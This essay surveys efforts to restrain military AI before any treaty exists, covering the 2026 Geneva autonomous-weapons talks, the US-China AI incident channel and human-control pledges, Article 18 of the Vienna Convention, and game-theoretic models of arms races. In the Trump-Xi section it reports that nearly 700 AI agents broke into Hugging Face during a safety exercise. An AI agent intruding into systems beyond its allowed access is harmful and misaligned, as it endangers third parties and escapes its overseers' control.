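# Limiting military AI before treaties exist

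## What does it mean to limit military AI before a treaty?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Much of it is routine, such as planning supplies, sorting intelligence reports and predicting when a helicopter will need a new part. It also includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. No binding agreement in force limits military AI as such. The forum that has come closest is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Turkish news channel A News reported that its members met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave a group of government experts two more years to work on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether the result will be binding.

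Pre-treaty restraint means that a state refrains from building, testing or deploying something although no binding agreement in force requires it to. The standing worry is the security dilemma, in which arms that one state buys for its own safety make its neighbours less safe, so they arm in response. Whether restraint can last despite this worry depends a good deal on what the state is holding back from, and "limiting military AI" could mean many things.

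### The layers of military AI

Traditional arms control limits or bans a category of weapon. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) argues that AI fits this model badly because it is "an enabler, not a weapon". Cleobury, who heads the arms control programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is right about the field as a whole, but military AI has several layers, and an inspector could count some of them much more easily than others.

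Compute is at the bottom. It consists of the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and it is bulky and expensive. A trained model is a compact, inexpensive file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Training also takes data, such as satellite photographs or radar returns, which people have often labelled by hand to show what is in each picture.

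None of this is military yet. The next layer is the software that builds a model into a military system. For example, it might pass video from a drone's camera through the model and send the result to an officer's screen or a missile's guidance system. The weapons are the layer after that. The last layer is the rules of use, the orders and doctrine that determine which targets are allowed, who must approve a strike and when an operator must break it off.

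Weapons and AI overlap less than the phrase "killer robots" implies. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its human operator, and A News points out that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI. They can attack when sensor readings match predefined target characteristics. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover some devices that contain no AI, but not a model that recommends targets to a human officer.

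### How capability grows without a weapon

The lower layers are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. An invented case shows what follows from this.

Suppose a country's agriculture ministry wants to know how much wheat is growing in the country. It buys ordinary camera drones and a cluster of chips. Its engineers train a general image-recognition model on many aerial photographs in which people have outlined fields and diseased patches, adjusting the model's weights until it labels new photographs correctly. The ministry ends up with the chips, the model, an archive of pictures of the countryside, a routine for labelling images and staff who know how to do this work.

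Now the army wants a model that finds artillery. A model that can already pick out edges, textures and outlines in overhead images keeps much of that skill when retrained to find something else, so it needs far fewer labelled pictures than a new model would. The army supplies photographs of guns and trucks, the engineers retrain their existing model on the same chips, and a software team connects its output to a targeting screen.

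Until the army made its request, nobody had bought a weapon or spent any of the defence budget, and an inspector counting weapons would have found none. Yet the country's military capability had grown every year. This growth is capability accumulation, and it includes chips, models, data and skills that nobody has put to military use.

Turning a crop-survey model into a targeting system takes more work. Unlike crops, military targets may hide, jam radio links or park next to a school. A model that gets one field in twenty wrong is still useful for crop statistics, but the same error rate could be disastrous in targeting. But starting from the crop model saves time, which matters to a rival who fears a breakout, a rapid or secret advance past a limit, meant to gain an advantage before anyone can respond. The response window is the time the rival has to detect the breakout and answer it before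 the advantage becomes decisive. Whether that window is long enough depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one (distinguishability) and how widely the technology has spread through the army and the economy (integration).

### What a limit can apply to

Limits also differ in the activity they restrict. A limit on holdings caps how many missiles, advanced chips or other items a state may own. A limit on development forbids creating something new. For AI, it might forbid training a model to choose human targets, even if the model never leaves the laboratory. A state can also develop a system but agree not to test it, or test it but agree not to deploy it with its forces. Or it can deploy the system and accept limits only on its use, such as keeping it away from cities.

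There are examples of most of these for older weapons, and Cleobury collects several. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each declared a halt to producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, which keeps their stocks from growing but does not shrink them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have declared a halt to nuclear tests. Russia's initiative against being the first to place weapons in outer space concerns deployment. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first concerns only their use, so it leaves China free to build as many as it wants.

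Outsiders can see some of these activities much better than others. Cleobury writes that a nuclear test or the destruction of a satellite would be obvious, but that it is hard to know whether a state has stopped making fissile material or is preparing to resume tests. Military AI seems even harder to observe. Much of the testing of a targeting model can take place inside a data centre, with no explosion or debris, so a halt to tests would lack the visibility that made it attractive for nuclear weapons.

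Use is the only activity for which states already have rules to build on. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. According to A News, its main duties require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether this is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that autonomous weapons make compliance harder because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. These duties also cover only the conduct of attacks, so they do not limit the number of chips, models or drones a state may accumulate beforehand.

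### What the law of treaties asks of states while they wait

Before a treaty can bind anyone, diplomats must negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes its form and content. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for making treaties, lets a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want.

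Next, states sign the treaty. Some routine treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but more important ones normally also require ratification. When ratification is required, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing does not bind the state to the treaty, but it expresses willingness to continue the process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then seeks any approval it needs at home, and consents to be bound by ratifying. The treaty must still enter into force, commonly after a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among them.

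All this can take years, and Dörr (2018) notes in the commentary chapter *Article 18* that the treaty's provisions do not bind the parties in the meantime unless they agree to apply them provisionally. The wait can also be indefinite. States opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, but it had still not entered into force when Cleobury wrote in late 2024, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification.

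Article 18 of the Vienna Convention applies during part of the period before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

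This is much less than a duty to comply. If a treaty gave its parties five years to scrap a class of autonomous drones, a signatory that kept flying its drones would probably be safe under Article 18, since the treaty itself would allow this for five years. A signatory that sold its whole fleet to a country outside the treaty, so that it had nothing left to scrap, would find its conduct much harder to defend. Many cases between these two are uncertain. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call the provision one of the most opaque in the convention, because it does not define when a state breaches it or make clear what the consequences of a breach are. A signatory can also end its obligation easily, by giving notice that it will not join the treaty. Gragl and Fitzmaurice cite a 2009 Russian decree that ordered such notice, under Article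 18, for the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed in 1994.

Article 18 imposes no duty before signature, although its drafters had proposed one. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) would have required a state that had agreed to negotiate to refrain from acts "tending to frustrate the object of a proposed treaty" while the negotiations lasted. Delegates criticised this proposal at the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *19th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968). Finland's delegate said it was too early to accuse anyone of frustrating a treaty until its content was known. Venezuela's delegate feared that the duty would deter states from entering negotiations. The Greek delegate asked how anyone would establish when negotiations had begun, and whether "talks about talks" counted. The British delegate pointed out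 that, oddly, a state would be bound during the negotiations, free once they ended, and bound again when it signed.

The proposal's defenders included the Dutch delegate, who argued that good faith mattered as much during negotiations as after signature, and that a state which wanted its freedom back could end the talks. That is a fair answer to the complaint about sovereignty, but it does little to address the Finnish objection, since a duty to protect the object of a treaty is hard to apply while the parties are still arguing about what the object is. The final Article 18 does not include the proposed paragraph.

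The Geneva discussions on autonomous weapons are at this early stage, or arguably have not reached it, since the experts have yet to recommend what legal form their text should take. A government can take part in those meetings while adding to its stock of autonomous weapons without violating Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A finished treaty might not bind that government either, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent.

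### The forms that restraint can take

Any limit beyond existing law therefore has to come from somewhere other than the coming treaty. There are six main forms.

| Form | Who is limited | Revocable? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral halt | The state that stops | Yes, and silently if the state never announced the halt | Nobody, apart from rivals who happen to be watching |
| Tacit restraint | Two or more rivals, each for as long as the others hold back | Yes; one side's return to building usually ends it | Each side watches the other by its own means |
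| Moratorium | The state or states that declare it | Yes, at some political cost | Usually nobody |
| Political declaration | The states that endorse it | Yes, without legal penalty | Usually nobody |
| Confidence-building measure | No one's forces; participants promise information or contact | Yes | Partners notice when a warning fails to arrive |
| Denial of inputs | The rival | Yes, but only by the state that denies | The denying state's own licensing and customs officials |

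One of these forms can turn into another. A government can halt unilaterally just by ending a programme's funding. If its rival notices and stops too, the two are practising tacit restraint, without a written agreement and perhaps without any discussion. If the government announces its halt, the halt becomes a moratorium, which Cleobury defines as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

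He adds that most states treat a political commitment of this kind as having the same effect as a legal one. That seems overstated, given his own examples. He reports that Russia said it would revoke its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles if the United States went ahead with plans to deploy them in Europe and Asia. He argues more convincingly that the longer states keep to a moratorium, the more others regard it as a norm and the harder it becomes to break, as with nuclear testing.

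For autonomous weapons, he suggests national moratoria on developing systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Each government could choose its own wording, which would avoid the long-running quarrels over definitions. He concedes that the resulting promises would differ from one another and invite disputes about what each one covers.

Whether a declaration is political or legally binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its name. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create binding obligations, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This looks more like a political declaration than a moratorium, because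 neither president announced that his country would stop anything it was doing. Cleobury, however, counts it as a form of moratorium.

A confidence-building measure requires less of governments. For example, two governments can set up a hotline or notify each other of exercises, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack, without reducing their forces.

Denial differs from other limits because the state that imposes it need not restrain itself. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival can go on buying them for its own army. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, separates three aims that arms control has served: disarmament, stability and advantage. Denial belongs under advantage, which aims to keep weapons technology from dangerous states while trustworthy ones preserve a favourable balance of power. The article treats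 this as a serious theory of how to prevent war. But the rival has agreed to nothing, is unlikely to see itself as dangerous, and has good reason to find another supplier or make its own chips.

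## What limits have states accepted so far?

Nothing binding limits military AI, but governments have made many non-binding commitments about it, most since 2023. The longest-running effort concerns autonomous weapons and reached a decision of sorts in Geneva in November 2026.

### The Geneva conference

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons review the treaty about every five years. Their seventh review conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026, and this time the delegates had a text to consider. A group of government experts had met for 30 days over three years under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

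The group finished on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for a preparatory meeting the following week. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting, not an official record. The elements include a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had long eluded the group. They affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement, and set out ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. Users must also be able to understand what the weapon is likely to do in different circumstances. Other provisions cover who is responsible for the results.

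Getting every government to agree required cutting parts of the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama's delegate regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France's delegate listed several gaps, including the lack of limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. That gap seems serious because a weapon that can change its own mission is hard to hold to any rule about where and what it may attack.

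The delegates then disagreed about what to do with the elements. Austria and South Africa wanted to start negotiations based on them, and Austria warned that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and said each state should choose its own form of human control. India worried about stigmatising a technology with legitimate uses. The United States asked for several more years, more sessions and specialist subgroups. China said only that it hoped for a mandate everyone could accept.

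Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency drawing on Reuters. Under the consensus rule, a single opponent could have blocked it. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference settled for "develop", according to that article, or "elaborate", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

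The experts' new two-year mandate is some progress, because it covers the instrument itself, where the old one covered only its elements, and lets them recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and their view looks better supported, because a binding protocol will need the consent of the same governments that resisted a mandate to negotiate one.

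The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants stricter limits than most governments do, urges states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the development and use of the rest, A News reports. A treaty that followed this advice would rule out some designs and uses, but it would not limit how many permitted weapons a state could own or how much computing power and data it could devote to them. The mandate, as reported, does not include a standstill during the two years of drafting.

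### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution, but its disarmament resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

Support for resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee grew by seven states between 2025 and October 2026. The 2025 vote was 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and 163 states voted in favour in 2026. The ICRC identifies the 163 as First Committee votes, so comparing them with full Assembly votes would wrongly suggest a slight decline. The full Assembly adopted resolutions on the subject by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024), and by 164 to 6 in 2025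 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

States also asked for more over time. In 2024 the Assembly asked only for informal consultations, because a few states, notably the United States, had strongly opposed a mandate for negotiations. The 2025 committee text asked the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, and in 2026 the majority called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). North Korea had boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo the week before the Geneva conference. A majority this large puts some pressure on the holdouts, but many of the states in it have no such weapons to give up.

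The Assembly also voted on two wider texts in December 2025, as reported in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The first, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, demanded human control and oversight of the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against it. Voting against the resolution does not imply support for letting machines launch missiles, and the United States had affirmed human control over nuclear use with China a year earlier. The text presented human control as a stopgap "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear-armed governments may have objected to that framing or to taking instructions from the Assembly.

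The other text, on military AI in general, arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United States and Russia voted against that one as well.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have made their own arrangements, beginning with a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not cover other military uses of AI.

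In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026). The summit then produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

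The two governments' accounts of this matched in substance but used different terms. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one, used "AI" throughout. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

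Most of the work remains after the two governments agree to have a channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a break-in had already happened outside any war, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

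Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in The Epoch Times. A later VOA report points out that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. That day the leaders did issue a written statement with Vladimir Putin, declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

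Without a text, it is hard to know what Trump and Xi agreed to, and Bessent described it in more than one way. His first version covers "any military decisions", which could rule out every weapon that selects its own targets. Later in the interview he made a much weaker promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times quotes him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a general ordered an offensive and then sent in ten thousand drones that pick their own targets, a human would have launched the operation, so the general would have kept the second promise but probably broken the first.

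"Involved" is just as vague. It might mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or has four seconds to press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He also thinks that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their adversaries. If so, they would lose some of that advantage by having a human check each decision carefully.

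### Confidence-building or arms control?

The War on the Rocks analysis, published before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. According to the analysis, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started an accidental war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran.

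Part of the case for this modest approach is that the alternatives are harder to achieve. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in a successor. AI is also harder to inspect than missiles, and governments that do not know how much military advantage it will bring are reluctant to give any of it up. Hotlines and notices require smaller concessions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. The two countries later added centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. An AI channel could develop in a similar way.

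But states can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency. According to the analysis, the talks can also become an end in themselves. Still, a rival that abruptly departs from an agreed routine gives some early warning.

The label fits the dialogue and the incident channel well. It fits the Shenzhen understanding less well, because a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would, if kept, restrict what armed forces do, which makes it more like a political declaration about use. The promise is also harder to check. China can tell whether the United States answered a call, but it has no obvious way to tell whether an American officer or a machine approved a particular strike.

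Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows. He argues that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to slow down. Bessent also seemed to treat the agreement on human involvement as separate from that rivalry when he said it had "nothing to do with competition". The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met.

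### Declarations, summits and national rules

A wider group of governments has endorsed general principles. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea convened the summit in The Hague, and the ICRC cited it as a sign of willingness to take political action. Governments that endorse the declaration say they will use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee its most consequential applications, train the people who operate it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not limit the size of a state's forces or how quickly it can expand them. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and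 Russia had not.

Support from the leading powers declined over the later summits. The United States and China both backed the call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the closing declaration, and fewer than half of the attending governments did. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, so its unwillingness to sign a rather similar document in 2026 suggests that the Political Declaration has lost standing too.

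National rules are more detailed. In the United States the main one is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve each target, though many people think it does. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed either.

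China also supports human control in principle. Its government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In 2022 it proposed to the Geneva experts a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop after activation and able to learn to exceed what humans expected of it, among other conditions. Few generals would want such a weapon, and because the ban would cover only weapons that met all the conditions, most autonomous weapons would remain legal.

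### The buildup continues

On 30 September 2026, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities. The Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its fiscal year 2026 budget. That figure excludes much of what military AI depends on, since the data centres and general models it uses are mostly privately owned.

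China's spending is harder to judge because its government announces one total for defence each year and gives no figure for AI. Its latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he is unlikely to agree to a cap soon.

Sorting the measures by what they govern shows how little they touch this growth.

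| Measure | What it governs | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | Drafting of rules on design and use | Two years of work ahead; legal form open |
| General Assembly resolutions | Talks, and calls for negotiations or human control | Not binding; the United States and Russia opposed the main texts |
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment from 2024 |
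| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Communication | Agreed; no announced threshold for notification |
| Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in military decisions | Oral; no written text |
| Political Declaration | How armed forces develop, test and use AI | Not binding; China and Russia outside it at the end of 2024 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Development, fielding and use of American autonomous weapons | National policy, with waivers |

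A state that kept to all of these limits would answer the hotline, have an officer authorise every major operation and review each new weapon design. It could still double its military data centres every year, train targeting models on all the satellite images it can buy, and fill warehouses with drones that have passed review. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to limiting this build-up, since a reviewer can stop a particular weapon before development begins. But it does not cap the number of weapons or limit the chips, general models and data used to build the next one. The measures aimed at accumulation are American export controls on advanced chips, which restrict China rather than the United States.

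## Why would a state hold back when its rival is not bound?

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither of them wants. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this problem, called the security dilemma, to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. Most of what protects a country can also threaten its neighbours, unlike window bars, which protect a house without threatening the people next door.

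Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis calls this half right, because Germany did build the fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

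The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can offset its rival's new forces with a smaller addition of its own, so each round of the race is smaller than the last. If attack does, it is too risky for a state to wait for clear evidence of what its rival is building. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can do as much damage as a real one. Most European leaders before 1914 expected a short war that would reward whoever moved first, and they armed accordingly, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defenders. It is unclear which side military AI favours. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them, and a government that expects attackers to be quicker has reason to hurry even if it is mistaken.

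### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain an advantage if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memorandum therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

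Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, sets out all four outcomes. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to state A and the second is the payoff to state B. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is therefore best for each state, whatever the other does. Both arm and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) notes that scholars have often described competition over arms levels this way.

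In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a state does worse by arming alone than by joining in mutual restraint:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice is to do whatever it expects B to do. With these payoffs, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is better than one in three. But if restraining while B arms would be a catastrophe for A, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, A would have to be about 85 per cent sure that B will restrain.

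Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

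Military AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lead is worth having even over a rival that has held back, and if the dangers of the technology are small or fall mostly on the loser. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes roughly this view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety immediately becomes less secure by this measure. The formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, so the conclusion that the race is a prisoner's dilemma follows almost automatically.

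Competition over military AI is an assurance game only if the technology also endangers the state that owns it, and that danger outweighs the value of a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing carries substantial risks even for the winner. It assigns a payoff of 5 to each country if neither races, 3 to a country that races alone and 0 to the country left behind.

That is plausible for a system its makers might lose control of. It is much less plausible for software that predicts when a helicopter will need a new part, or for a better targeting model, which seems to endanger mainly the other side. Autonomous weapons could fit either game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models make such choices, presents a limit on autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma. But the public in that scenario fears both falling behind and unleashing technology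 nobody can control. If the second fear were strong enough, the minister negotiating the limit would be in an assurance game instead.

More fear does not always lead to restraint, though. If both states come to see a mutual race as the worst outcome, they are playing chicken. Each would rather give way than race, so each tries to convince the other that it will never stop.

### When repetition sustains restraint

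States repeatedly choose whether to arm or hold back. Jervis points out that arming is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one that goes on indefinitely, because a state that cheats today can suffer for it later.

In each period, a state's payoff is T if it cheats while its rival holds back, C if both hold back, and R if both arm. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff received a period from now. It is low if a government is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. In this model, each state holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then arms permanently. Discovery takes k periods.

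A state that always restrains gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and R from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + R·dᵏ]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if C ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + R·dᵏ, which rearranges to:

dᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

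| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But slow detection undermines restraint whatever the exact payoffs. Two rivals with a discount factor of 0.8 could sustain restraint if they detected cheating within three periods, but not if detection took six.

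Restraint also depends on the payoffs. It is easier when both sides dread an arms race and harder when cheating would bring a large gain. When discovery takes six periods, the rivals would need a discount factor of about 0.95 if cheating brought 9 instead of 5, but only about 0.76 if a mutual arms race brought −5 instead of 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers building limits into AI chips, similarly argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. A state that stops deploying weapons but keeps buying chips and training models would start that race from a strong position, so this buildup raises the temptation to cheat even while everyone keeps to the limit.

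The derivation also assumes that the victim can still respond. If the cheater gains a decisive advantage first, it keeps getting T, and no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice. The delay k therefore has to include the time to notice a breakout and respond to it, and it must fit within the response window. Closer monitoring shortens the delay, but it costs money and can expose secrets, which affects how long a pause can last.

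And restraint is never the only stable outcome. If each state expects the other to arm, both will, however patient they are.

### How restraint can start without talks

Rivals can influence each other without negotiating, through what they choose to build or not build. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that conflict and common interest usually coexist, so even enemies have something to bargain over. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, call it tacit bargaining when a state tries to change another's policy through its own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges, to reach a result that needs some voluntary cooperation from both.

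Schelling thought that rivals who cannot talk tend to settle on limits that stand out. The armies of the Second World War could settle on using no gas without discussing it, but "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and when. For military AI, "no machine decides to launch a nuclear weapon" stands out in the same way, but a cap on the share of targets that software may recommend does not, since no percentage is more obvious than any other. A rival would struggle to observe whether a state was keeping to either limit.

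Rivals can also divide a big concession into small ones, an idea that Jervis takes from Schelling. Each side then learns whether the other has cooperated before risking much, and has little to gain from cheating on any single step.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this into a procedure in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small reduction in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites its rival to choose a step in return. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the government's next step can be bigger. If the rival does nothing, the government continues with small steps for a while, because a suspicious rival may need to see several before it believes them. The government responds to any attempt to exploit these steps.

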